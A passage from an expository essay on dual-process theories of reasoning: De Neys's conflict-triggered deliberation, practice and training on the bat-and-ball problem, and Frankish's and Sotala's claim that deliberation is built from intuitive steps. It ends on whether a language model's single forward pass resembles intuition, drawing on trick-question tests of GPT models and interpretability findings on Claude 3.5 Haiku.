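U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

with deliberation continuing for as long as U is greater than some threshold d. Take d to be 0.5. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" only 0.1, then U is 0.2 and the person answers 10 cents without further thought. Someone who has met similar puzzles might have strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. Her U is 0.8, so she deliberates. If checking the sum brings "10 cents" down to 0.1 while "5 cents" stays at 0.6, U becomes 0.5, which is no longer above the threshold, and she answers 5 cents.

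People who answer incorrectly often show signs of such a conflict. They take longer over problems that contain a trap than over similar problems without one, and they are less confident of their answers, even under a deadline and memory load. But some researchers have failed to find the effect, and the lower confidence could have other causes, such as slightly harder wording.

De Neys's paper appeared with more than thirty commentaries, and some commentators complained that dual-process theorists had given up exclusivity long ago. Aliya Dewey's commentary defends a version of exclusivity that concerns which response a person selects. A person might think of both answers intuitively but still need to deliberate to choose the less tempting one. Dewey considers this at least coherent. It would also explain why a weak intuition of the right answer helps most people so little.

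Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi study how people monitor their own thinking. In *We know what stops you from thinking forever* (2023), they object that De Neys leaves out much of what researchers in their field already know about confidence and the regulation of effort. Ackerman had earlier proposed that people settle for less confidence the longer they spend on a problem. In terms of the formula, d would rise with time, so people could stop while still quite unsure. With a fixed threshold, they would continue until they were satisfied, which is implausible because people sometimes give up on problems such as crosswords.

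Commentators also noted that people differ in how much doubt they can tolerate, and that some become confident too soon by finding support for the answer they already prefer. This may be what happens to many of Meyer and Frederick's participants. Uncertainty can fall because a person has found the right answer or because she has talked herself into the wrong one, and De Neys's rule tells her to stop in both cases. (Reasoning models can also stop too early or go on too long.)

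### An attempt to model the trigger

In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) turned such ideas into mathematical models and fitted them to data from two-response experiments. They started from a race model, which psychologists often use for simple decisions. In this model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the answer whose evidence first reaches a set boundary. One parameter controls how fast evidence builds up, and another controls inhibition.

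The default model used the same parameters for the first and final answers. In a second group of models, inhibition and the speed of accumulation could change between the two answers, as they should if deliberation works differently from intuition. In a third group, the changes depended on how confident the person was in her first answer, as De Neys's account suggests. In one of these models, confidence changed the height of the boundary, and therefore how much evidence she needed before answering again.

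The default model fitted best overall and for around 70 percent of individuals. The model whose boundary depended on confidence fitted better for a minority. Purcell and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that the same mechanisms may underlie intuitive and deliberate reasoning. That would fit the composition claim and count against the strong version of premise 1.

There is a reason for caution apart from the unfinished checks that they mention themselves. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion,

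BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest probability that the model can give to the data. Lower is better, so every extra parameter has to earn its place. Two-response experiments often have few problems per person (sixteen in Bago and De Neys's), and with so little data a real but modest difference between the two stages might not improve the fit enough to pay for the parameters that describe it. The result also doesn't reveal whether deliberation has steps. A race model treats each answer as a single build-up of evidence, whatever the person was doing in the meantime.

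### How practice turns procedures into intuitions

If people have correct intuitions about the bat-and-ball problem, they most likely acquired them through practice. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan gave an influential account of how skills become automatic. At first a person can solve a problem only by following a procedure, such as counting two letters on from A to find that "A + 2" is C. Each time she does so, she stores a memory of that problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, she starts the procedure and begins retrieving all the stored memories at the same time, and she uses whichever gives an answer first.

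More memories make a quick win more likely. Suppose that each takes a random time to come to mind, exponentially distributed with mean m and independent of the others. The fastest of n memories then takes m/n on average, so if one memory takes a second, ten take a tenth of a second. With a broader family of distributions, Logan derived a power law,

T = a + b n^(−c),

in which the response time T falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, as it does in many studies of practice. In this theory the procedure itself need not get any faster. The person simply stops needing it.

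Boissin and colleagues tested whether a short explanation could produce correct intuitions. In their second study, 47 people had training and 43 did not. The trained group tried three bat-and-ball problems and after each one read why the tempting answer fails and what the correct answer is. These are the average percentages of correct answers on problems with a trap:

| Group | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
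|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 8.3 | 54.0 | 15.3 | 62.5 |
| Untrained | 5.2 | 11.3 | 6.4 | 12.1 |

Training improved people's first answers almost exactly as much as their final ones. After training, 84 percent of correct final answers had been correct from the start. So most of those who learned to solve the problem now got it right on their first answer and didn't need to correct themselves.

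Two months later, 34 of the trained participants came back. Before any new training, 40 percent of their first answers were correct, down from 58 percent just after the original session but still far above their score before it.

Repetition without explanation helps much less. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 bat-and-ball problems in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*. When people learned, the improvement was robust and as likely to come from immediate insight as from careful deliberation. But Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) report in *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* that few people learn this way and that simple feedback helps only a little.

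Logan's theory alone doesn't explain the training result. Boissin and colleagues changed the objects and amounts every time, so people could not have been recalling a stored answer. But they could have learned a shortcut, such as halving whatever answer comes to mind. To test for this, the researchers asked for the price of one ball if a bat and two balls cost $2.60 in total and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. The tempting answer is 60 cents, halving it gives 30, and the correct answer is 15. Correct first answers to such questions rose by 23 percentage points in the trained group and 6 in the untrained group, so at least some people had acquired a quick version of the method.

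It was a narrow achievement all the same. Training made no difference to other trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. (You are second.)

The study also bears on De Neys's account of switching. After training, people who still gave a wrong first answer were 30 points less confident in it than in their answers to problems without a trap, compared with 5 points before training. On De Neys's account, this doubt should have made many of them deliberate, and perhaps it did. But they corrected themselves in only about 10 percent of trials and were wrong both times in 36 percent. Doubt may be enough to start deliberation, but to correct a wrong answer, people also need to know what to do next.

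### What this means for premise 2

If De Neys is roughly right, people don't have to make a deliberate decision to deliberate. Deliberation starts when they are uncertain among their intuitions and stops when that uncertainty declines, and both can happen without controlled attention. Type 1 processing could then control deliberation, as the composition claim requires. Otherwise, the claim's defenders would have to add a separate controller to arrange the quick operations, which is the kind of extra mechanism they hope to avoid.

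This doesn't establish premise 2, because one process can switch on another without being part of it. Frankish extends De Neys's account so that Type 1 processing also chooses each step of deliberation, which comes much closer to the composition claim than the switching model does.

Practice provides a different kind of support for the composition claim, the idea that slow reasoning is built from quick operations. Every adult who halves ten cents at a glance once had to work it out. Deliberation can therefore turn into quick operations, which are then available as steps in longer deliberations. But because these quick operations came from slow reasoning, the composition claim can be true only if a person also has some quick operations that she never had to learn by deliberating.

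The two-response results make the claim harder to test on the problems psychologists know best. Someone who types "5 cents" in answer to the bat-and-ball problem after six seconds may have had a single intuition or taken two practised steps in a row, and neither her speed nor her confidence shows which. A problem like 2 × 22,341 is a better test because people have to work out intermediate results to reach the answer.

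## The claim that deliberation is built from intuitive steps

Kahneman's example of a System 2 task is the multiplication 17 × 24, which few people can answer at a glance. But Kaj Sotala (2019), in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, observes that one part of it, 10 × 24 = 240, feels about as automatic as 2 + 2 = 4. If the other parts are like this too, the calculation is a chain of quick operations with some bookkeeping in between. One common method goes roughly as follows:

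| Step | What comes to mind | What working memory must hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look at 17 × 24 | No answer, but 17 is 10 + 7 | The problem, and the plan to multiply each part by 24 |
| 10 × 24 | 240 | 240, and that 7 × 24 is still to do |
| 7 × 20 | 140 | 240, 140, and that 7 × 4 is still to do |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 240, 140, 28 |
| 140 + 28 | 168 | 240, 168 |
| 240 + 168 | 408 | 408 |

Most adults know the products in the middle column by heart, or nearly so. They are less likely to know the last sum, and someone who can't see at once that 240 and 168 make 408 will split it again, adding 40 and 68 first and then the hundreds. The composition claim allows this, but it requires the splitting to end in operations that need hardly any working memory.

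Most of the effort seems to go into the right-hand column. A person who forgets the 240 while working out 7 × 24 has to go back, even though she knows every fact she needs.

Something also has to select each step. Halfway through 17 × 24, there is little to choose, because the plan leaves only 7 × 24 to do. At the start there are several routes. For example, someone who notices that 24 is almost 25 can work out 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17. If she has practised such tricks, the idea occurs to her without her first deliberating about which route to think of.

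### Three strengths of the claim

In the weakest version of the claim that slow thinking rests on quick thinking, Type 1 processes only supply inputs such as number facts, word meanings and a first guess. Almost every dual-process theorist accepts this version, and it is compatible with a separate system doing all the reasoning from those inputs.

A stronger claim is that Type 1 processes also start and steer deliberation. In De Neys's account of switching, they start and stop it. Evans went further in a 2012 passage that Sotala quotes. He compared the resources people use for a reasoning task to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband, and argued that a rapid preconscious process must assemble each one. He called the feeling that we choose the course of our own thoughts an illusion. But even if fast processes assemble these resources, some of the resources might be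 used only for deliberation.

The composition claim rules that out. Under this claim, Type 1 operations do all the reasoning, while working memory holds the results and attention keeps them there. Of the three claims, only this one gives a reason to expect that a language model needs no new kind of reasoning component.

The claim that deliberation is built from intuitive steps is worth disputing only if it means that deliberation consists of operations people also use when they aren't deliberating, such as recalling a fact, recognising a face or understanding a sentence. If Type 1 processing is defined as whatever doesn't depend on working memory, the claim is true by definition, because any process that does depend on working memory has parts small enough not to, such as the activity of a single neuron.

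### Talking oneself through a problem

Keith Frankish defends a version that meets this condition in "Technology and the Human Minds", his chapter of *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito. He begins with long division on paper. At one step, a child might have to take two from seven. She sees immediately that the answer is five and writes it down. She writes it deliberately, but the answer itself comes from Type 1 processing. The procedure replaces a problem she can't solve intuitively with a series of problems she can. Frankish calls this "deliberative mastication".

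The figures on the page then serve as new input to the child, just as figures written by a teacher would. Frankish calls this autostimulation, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and thinks speech is its most powerful form. When someone asks herself aloud where she left the remote control, she hears the question, and her quick processes respond to it as they would if someone else had asked.

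People also learn to do this silently, with inner speech and mental pictures. Attention keeps the imagined words or pictures in working memory, where all the quick subsystems can respond to them. For example, you can count the windows in your house by picturing each room in turn.

Frankish argues that thinking is Type 2 when it involves such intentional acts, whether on paper or in the head, and that Type 1 processing involves none. He can therefore claim that the two types differ in kind even though the same subsystems do the reasoning in both. He describes System 2 as a virtual system, like an operating system running on a computer's hardware. It consists of habits that people learn from one another and that reorganise what the brain already does.

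Frankish gives several reasons why talking to herself can help a person deliberate, even though all the knowledge she uses is already in her memory. Subsystems with no direct connection can share information by putting it into words. People also talk to themselves in ways they have learned, and with a goal in mind. Finally, each question brings up some memories instead of others, and these affect what comes to mind next. The multiplication illustrates the benefit, since a person can know every fact in the table for years without knowing that 17 × 24 is 408.

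Peter Carruthers applies a similar account to Wason's card task in his blog post *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*. With the cards A, D, 3 and 7 and the rule that an A has a 3 on the other side, his example runs like this:

1. Jane's first intuition is to turn over only the A.
2. She is reflective by habit, so she pauses. The task stirs up various memories, which compete for her attention.
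3. The winner comes out as inner speech. She remembers that she once took a logic course and asks herself what it taught her.
4. Her own question sets off another search of memory. This time she recalls a formula from the class, that one should look for a case where the first part of the rule is true and the second part false.
5. She sees that she has to turn over the A and the 7.

Every cycle consists of a search, a competition and a piece of inner speech or imagery that starts the next search. Carruthers uses the example to argue against the idea of a special workspace in which beliefs and other attitudes are themselves conscious. In his view, working memory for words and images, a disposition to reflect, and some learned rules and procedures are enough.

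The last step of the example takes more reasoning than it appears to. The 7 matters only because there might be an A on its hidden side, and the formula doesn't mention hidden sides. Jane could get there by considering each card in turn and asking whether its other side could break the rule. She might answer each of these four questions at a glance, but it is easy to forget to ask about the 7. Her logic course had also already taught her much of what she needed. The example shows how someone could apply a method she has learned, but provides little evidence about how anyone found the method.

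### What is left over

Sotala also argues that deliberation is built from intuitive steps, but he starts from Evans and Stanovich's definition, in which Type 2 processing uses working memory. Working memory can't supply or transform its own contents, so other processes have to, and Sotala thinks these are mostly Type 1.

To avoid relying on arithmetic alone, he goes through the first ten examples of System 2 activity in Kahneman's book. Counting the letter a on a page, for instance, requires quickly recognizing each letter and keeping a running total in working memory. Walking faster than usual requires quickly and repeatedly comparing one's actual speed with the intended one. He says he isn't sure what happens in one harder example, searching memory to identify a surprising sound. These analyses rest on introspection, so they show only that such a breakdown is possible.

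Sotala's conclusion is weaker than Frankish's. Sotala says Type 2 reasoning is largely made of Type 1 components, but that a few parts are used only for Type 2, including the memory stores and something that holds rules for what to do with their contents. Frankish thinks the brain has no subsystem designed solely for Type 2 thinking. In his account, working memory and attention are also separate from the quick subsystems, but they serve purposes other than Type 2 thinking as well.

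Researchers working with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene have tried to work out what the leftover part might be. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) start by observing that the brain does many things at once but carries out successive steps slowly, at 100 to 500 milliseconds each. They simulated a network of neurons in which sensory processors work in parallel and feed into a "router". Another group of neurons represents the current instruction, such as which response to make to a high tone. These neurons let only the relevant neurons in the router build up evidence, and the network responds when the activity of those router neurons reaches a threshold.

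When two stimuli arrive close together, the simulated network processes both at the sensory stage, but the router handles them one at a time while a memory buffer holds the second. The resulting delays match those of people who do two tasks in quick succession. But Zylberberg and colleagues included only two tasks and built in a group of router neurons for each pairing of stimulus and response. They did not try to explain how a brain could store the large repertoire of tasks that a general reasoner needs.

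If each of the six rows in the multiplication table took 100 to 500 milliseconds, the whole calculation would take 0.6 to 3 seconds. Many people need longer, so the rows probably contain further steps, or some of the facts are slow to come to mind.

*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) extends the idea to whole mental programs. The title refers to Alan Turing's imaginary computer, which performs any calculation through a series of simple operations. The paper proposes that each step involves a great deal of parallel processing, after which a slow serial system selects what to do next. The serial system uses productions, which are rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Groups of neurons accumulate evidence for different productions, and the winning production changes what is in memory or in the senses. This creates a new situation and starts another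 cycle.

Whether this supports the composition claim depends on how one classifies the router. The router is an extra component, and the quick processors don't form a chain without it. But it only selects, through the kind of race that psychologists use to model simple choices, and doesn't work anything out itself.

### An experiment with two operations

The multiplication has too many steps for an experimenter to follow. Sackur and Dehaene (2009) reduced the problem to two steps in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*. People saw a digit, added two to it or subtracted two from it, and then compared the result with five. For example, subtracting two from 6 gives 4, so the answer is "smaller".

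In one of the four experiments, a second stimulus (a mask) followed the digit so quickly that people did not consciously see the digit, but they still had to answer. Dehaene's (2009) lecture on this work, *Les limites du traitement subliminal*, compares four tasks with the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8. People did better than chance when they named the hidden digit, did the arithmetic on it or compared it with five, but performed at chance when they had to do the arithmetic and then the comparison.

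That result comes from trials in which the chain gives a different answer from a shortcut, which is to skip the arithmetic and compare the original digit with five. The shortcut usually gives the right answer anyway. With these four digits, it fails only for 4 + 2, where the original digit is smaller than five but the result is larger, and for 6 − 2, where the original digit is larger than five but the result is smaller.

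The obvious interpretation is that the single operations can run on their own, but linking them requires something more. The composition claim would predict this if an unseen digit can set off a quick operation but the result doesn't get into working memory. Alternatively, the chain might run but be too unreliable to detect. In a made-up example, if a hidden digit leads to the correct side of five in 60 percent of cases at the first step, and the second step is also right in 60 percent, a chain with independent errors gives the right answer in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of cases, which an experimenter could easily mistake for chance.

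In the experiments with visible digits, the comparison seemed to begin before the arithmetic was complete, and at first it used the original digit as its input. For example, a person subtracting two from 6 was already starting to compare the 6 with five. So the steps overlap, and an early one doesn't simply pass its result to the next. This doesn't fit the simple picture in the multiplication table, but autonomous processes should behave this way. Part of the effort of deliberation may lie in preventing a step from running too soon.

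Passing a result from one step to the next also takes time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two quick tasks in sequence, either independent or linked. Linking the tasks made them slower and their timing more variable, beyond the usual effects of doing one task after another.

Later experiments complicate the claim that only conscious processing can combine things. The lecture *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes work by Simon van Gaal and colleagues on phrases such as "happy war". A mismatch like this produces a characteristic brain wave, the N400, even when people don't consciously see the first word. Putting "very" or "not" in front changes the wave, also without awareness. The brain apparently works out that a war that is not happy is less odd than a very happy one, which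 requires combining three words.

This ability works only over short distances. In another study that Dehaene describes, people saw a sentence in which only the first and last words were visible. A hidden subject affected the brain's response to the final verb if at most one word separated them, but not if they were further apart. Dehaene tentatively concludes that unseen information fades before the brain can integrate it. If so, quick processes can combine a little information by themselves, but a longer chain needs a store that keeps its contents. This agrees with the composition claim only indirectly, because the experimenters controlled what people could see, not working memory itself.

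### Two arguments from Frankish

One of Frankish's two general arguments for preferring his account to a separate System 2 is that the usual theories don't explain what carries out the reasoning. They mention working memory, explicit representations and executive control, but none of these draws an inference. Something has to get from "all the boxes are full" and "this is a box" to "this is full", and he finds dual-process theorists "strangely silent" about what it is. He answers that the quick subsystems do it in small steps.

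The failure of other theories to describe an engine for deliberation is not strong evidence that deliberation is built from intuitive steps, since the engine might exist without anyone having described it. The production system of Dehaene's group is also a fairly detailed candidate. If its productions turn out to include rules of inference that people use only when they deliberate, then deliberation does have an engine that isn't Type 1.

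Frankish's other argument concerns evolution. A separate System 2 would be able to think about distant places, abstractions and things that never happened. He doubts that our ancestors faced any problem that would have favoured such a general reasoner over something simpler. Evolution seems instead to have added specialised subsystems to the human brain, such as those for language and for understanding other people, and to have improved existing ones. Other animals already have forms of working memory, attention and executive control, and he thinks that language probably began as a tool of social life. With these abilities, people could have invented deliberation by first helping each other with questions and advice, then doing the same for themselves aloud, and finally doing it silently.

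This account is attractive because it explains a powerful new ability without assuming that a new organ evolved to produce it, but it is hard to test. Frankish allows that people who had learned to prompt themselves may have gained such an advantage that evolution then favoured brains that picked up the habit easily. He expects these changes to have been fairly minor, but even a minor change in wiring could have been crucial, and we cannot tell from his argument whether it was.

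*Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people have several internal "languages of thought", for mathematics, music and shapes among other things, which combine a few symbols into nested programs. These languages depend on brain circuits outside the classical language areas. If that is right, inner speech is not the main medium of human reasoning, and our species may have acquired more new mental mechanisms than Frankish supposes.

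He has a better reply to the brain-imaging evidence that deliberate and intuitive answers involve different regions. His claim is compatible with a person using different subsystems when she deliberates than when she guesses. Talking herself through a problem may well involve more of them, along with attention and working memory.

### What chooses the next step?

The most natural objection is that something has to select the intuitive steps and put them in order. If that takes deliberate decisions, the regress about how deliberation starts arises again at every step. If nothing selects the steps, it is hard to see why they would lead to an answer.

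Frankish replies that selecting the next step is itself a quick process. Subsystems compete to control what a person does or says next, and the outcome depends on her goals, learned habits and hunches about what tends to work. She doesn't need a plan for the whole chain. She can try something, see what happens and try something else, and she may reach many dead ends.

Computer models show that deliberation can be built from intuitive steps, at least in simple cases. *The human Turing machine* proposes a competition between accumulators. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* works through the steps of adding two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. The system brings the 6 into the focus of attention and uses it as a cue to recall the sentence "six plus two equals eight". It produces the eight, brings back the list of digits and moves on to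 the 3. The goal has to stay available in working memory throughout. In a related model, *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture*, a component called the central executive chooses such steps through statistical decisions rather than explicit rules.

So the regress can stop, but the steps still have to be good ones. In these examples the next step is nearly always obvious from the goal, as it is in the middle of a multiplication. In a hard proof or a difficult diagnosis it isn't, and reasoning well depends on picking good steps. According to the composition claim, this skill is intuitive, so a good reasoner must have very good intuitions. That fits the people Meyer and Frederick call hopeless. They knew their answer was wrong and could presumably halve ten cents, but the right next step didn't occur to them.

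### Suppositions and rules

Cognitive decoupling seems harder for quick processes to achieve, because they respond to whatever is in front of them, while hypothetical thinking requires considering something without believing it. Frankish answers that mental images and imagined sentences can represent situations that aren't real. Someone choosing a picnic spot can picture each place and notice how she feels about it. Sotala thinks that copying something into working memory already separates it from the process that produced it. When multiplying 17 × 24, for example, a person works on 10 × 24 while keeping the original problem intact.

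These answers explain how a person can have the content of a supposition in mind, but not what marks it as a supposition. On Frankish's account, the quick subsystems treat an imagined scene much as they would a real one, which is why imagining the picnic is informative. Something then has to stop the person from concluding that she is at the lake. It may be enough that she remembers calling up the picture herself, or that she keeps a word like "suppose" in mind, though neither is a complete explanation.

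This account has the advantage of helping to explain why suppositions and beliefs about reality interfere with each other in experiments on belief bias. We would expect this if the same subsystems handle both. A system built specifically for hypothetical thinking ought to keep them apart better.

Rules raise a different difficulty for this claim. Practice can explain why 7 × 4 brings 28 to mind, but people can also follow rules they have never seen before. A person told to add three to every even number and leave odd numbers alone will turn 6 into 9 on the first attempt. She has no stored association between 6 and 9 under this rule, so she has to treat "every even number" as a slot that 6 can fill.

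A defender of the composition claim can say that someone applying the rule "if a number is even, add three" to 6 repeats the rule to herself, and that understanding it is a quick operation. She then recognizes that 6 is even and adds three to get 9. This explanation works, but only because understanding the rule includes substituting 6 for "a number", which is the hard part. People understand most sentences without effort, including new ones, so it is fair to count comprehension as Type 1. Type 1 processing then includes much more than association and gut feeling.

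Some evidence suggests that ordinary neural machinery could fill such slots. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes how circuits might give a variable a value, as in x = 5, check whether two variables have the same value, and retrieve a value for use elsewhere. It demonstrates the network on simplified arithmetic and on puzzles about moving blocks. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) uses the same kind of machinery to perform three chained tasks and compares its speed and accuracy with people's. But the researchers designed these circuits for the purpose, so the models show only that such a mechanism is possible, and the human brain may work differently.

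Premise 2 is reasonably well supported but not proven. Hardly anyone doubts that quick processes feed deliberation, and there are good accounts of how they could steer it. But the evidence that they carry out all of deliberation comes mostly from small arithmetic tasks, where we would expect a longer calculation to include memorised facts. The strongest rival is a view like Sotala's, on which nearly every step is Type 1 but some of the processes that arrange the steps are not.

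### Why having the parts is not enough

The composition claim doesn't imply that anything with Type 1 processing can easily acquire Type 2. Other animals are the clearest counterexample. On Frankish's account, many of them have quick subsystems, attention and some working memory, but they don't do long division. People also had these parts long before they made much use of them. Frankish is tempted to connect deliberation with the spread of art, religion and complex technology between 30,000 and 60,000 years ago.

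Frankish follows a tradition, going back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which children learn to deliberate with help from adults. Adults guide a child through problems with questions and suggestions, and the child then learns to give herself the same guidance, first aloud and later silently.

In 2021 Frankish applied this to artificial intelligence. He compared programming general reasoning directly to writing an operating system without a computer to run it on. It might be possible in principle, but the programmer would have to reproduce all the knowledge and abilities that quick subsystems supply in people. He thought it would be more practical to build artificial creatures with Type 1 minds, including goals, social instincts, perception and a means of communication. With luck and careful adjustment of their goals, the creatures would begin to prompt each other and then themselves.

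He doubted that engineering alone would be enough. The creatures would also need institutions and a culture to preserve what they learned, and people would have to teach them by asking the kinds of questions adults ask children. He expected this to take many years and the machines to be "demanding, reckless, accident-prone" pupils. He therefore thought it alarmist to worry that AI systems would soon escape human control.

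AI development has not followed that timetable. In his February 2026 lecture, Dehaene said that AI was increasingly capturing both systems and that a version of Google's Gemini 3 had just reached 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That score doesn't establish that the model deliberates in Frankish's sense, but the model reached it without first being raised in an artificial society.

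Frankish may still have been right that the habits of deliberation have to come from a culture. He imagined pupils acquiring them by living among others. If a language model acquires them, it does so from an enormous amount of text. That text includes worked sums, proofs and arguments of every quality, but usually leaves out the false starts people made and what they said to themselves along the way.

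## Whether a single pass through a language model resembles intuition

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, no matter how much deliberation its training text records, and many researchers regard such a pass as the machine equivalent of intuition. In 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues called language models a "giant pseudo System 1". Riedmiller (2025) develops the idea in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, arguing that neural networks, which include language models, match System 1, while programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules match System 2. She concludes that intelligence requires both.

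Premise 3 requires only that a forward pass resemble a Type 1 operation in the respects that matter when operations form a chain. The pass must produce something useful without help from working memory and leave the result where a later pass can use it. The program meets the second requirement by adding each new token to the input. It is harder to say whether a pass works without anything like working memory.

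### Likenesses and differences

Some similarities between a single pass and intuition come from the model's design. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do extra computation on a difficult question before it writes something. Each layer handles many pieces of information in parallel. The model also gets its skill from seeing a vast number of examples, as a chess master does. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) adds that models have no built-in short-term memory in which to re-examine an assumption or test an alternative. Intermediate results exist either as activations, the numbers the layers produce, or as text the model has already written.

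People's intuitions often come with feelings, and some depend on evolved modules. A forward pass has no such modules, and there is little reason to think it has feelings. Feelings matter here because, in De Neys's account, uncertainty between intuitions starts deliberation. A model's probabilities could carry similar information, but if "10" has a probability of 0.48 and "5" has 0.45, the program picks one and continues, because nothing in the basic design triggers further reasoning when the probabilities are close.

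A single pass also draws on much wider knowledge than any person's intuition does. A model may immediately answer a question about medieval law or organic chemistry that a well-read person would have to look up.

Much of this knowledge came from other people's deliberation. A model can learn to write 408 after "17 × 24 =" from pages whose writers did the multiplication. The text also conveys what people think of deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) reports that two ChatGPT models rated deliberation above intuition much as people do, probably because the preference is common in their training text. (Praising careful thought doesn't require any.)

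### Trick questions for successive models

One way to test the resemblance is to give models puzzles that mislead people. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and 455 people, using 150 problems modelled on the three questions in Frederick's test. One problem is how long a colony of bats takes to fill half a cave if it doubles every day and fills the whole cave in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct one is 59.

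| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smaller version (curie) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3, larger version (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models mostly failed to interpret the questions correctly. Larger models interpreted them well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and the largest versions of GPT-3 gave it more often than people did. Within about a year, newer models had almost stopped making this mistake.

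In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), Hagendorff and Fabi found the tempting errors in models from other developers too, and looked for what triggered them in GPT-3. When they removed "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, so that simple subtraction gave the right answer, the model got all of them right. When they removed "doubles" from problems like the one about the cave, it got 98 percent right. The model was apparently responding to the same wording that misleads people.

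This is good evidence of an outward resemblance, but weaker evidence about mechanism. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that GPT-3's tempting errors can only come from a process like System 1, because the model lacks the machinery for System 2. This argument assumes premise 3, so it can't support that premise. The model could also have learned the errors from people's writing, although Hagendorff and Fabi think imitation is only part of the explanation, since the errors were systematic on problems the model had not seen. They also write that intuitions "obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside these models, which may be true but isn't obvious.

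Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether the two ChatGPT models, which usually wrote out their reasoning, needed to do so to succeed. When told to give the shortest possible answer and not to explain it, both models stopped writing out steps. The accuracy of the GPT-3.5 version didn't change significantly, and that of the GPT-4 version fell by only 7 percentage points, to 88 percent. The older GPT-3 never wrote out steps unprompted. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 always wrote them out, and its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent. Tempting errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, but other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent, so the model often made a different mistake instead of the tempting one.

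Kosinski told Hope Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, that language models can only "intuit the next word in a sentence". Because they can solve problems without writing out the steps, he thinks their intuitions may be better than ours. But a model could also solve a problem like the bat and ball by subtracting and then halving within a single pass. As with people, the answer alone doesn't show whether it did.

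### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

The original bat-and-ball problem is widely available online, usually with its solution, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that a model can reason. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore wrote new versions. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera.

New objects and prices prevent a model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the method, and it can pick up a method from a small number of solved examples. In another of their experiments, they put solved problems of the same type before each question, without changing GPT-3's parameters. Accuracy rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven examples on problems like the one about the cave, and from 0 to 78 percent after thirty on the bat-and-ball type. Each type has a simple recipe, such as subtracting one day or halving the tempting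 answer. Some of the people whom Boissin and colleagues trained seem to have learned the same kind of shortcut.

Questions with a false assumption are harder to answer with a memorised procedure. One asks which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but the question tempts people to answer "Antoni Gaudí" without correcting the city. Hagendorff and colleagues counted this answer as a tempting error only if the model gave the right city when asked separately. GPT-3 identified the false assumption in 18 percent of such questions, and the two ChatGPT models did so in 74 and 88 percent. Memorising puzzles seems unlikely to explain all of this improvement. But OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained the ChatGPT models, and that training may have taught them to detect faulty questions in general.

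Hagendorff and colleagues also published their problems, so newer models may have trained on them. A high score on the same problems today would be much weaker evidence.

### What happens inside a pass

Researchers can now examine some of the processing inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced part of the model with an approximate copy built from 30 million "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a sum ending in 5. They traced how these features influenced one another as the copy processed a particular text, then checked their account by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

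One text was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to "Austin" also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". So the model identified the state and used the result to find the capital, even though the word "Texas" did not appear in the text.

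The model also completed (4 + 5) × 3 with 27. The features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely output, but other features indicated that the expression continued, and the model used the 9 in the multiplication instead. A child who does this calculation in her head has to do something similar, and psychologists would say she holds the 9 in working memory.

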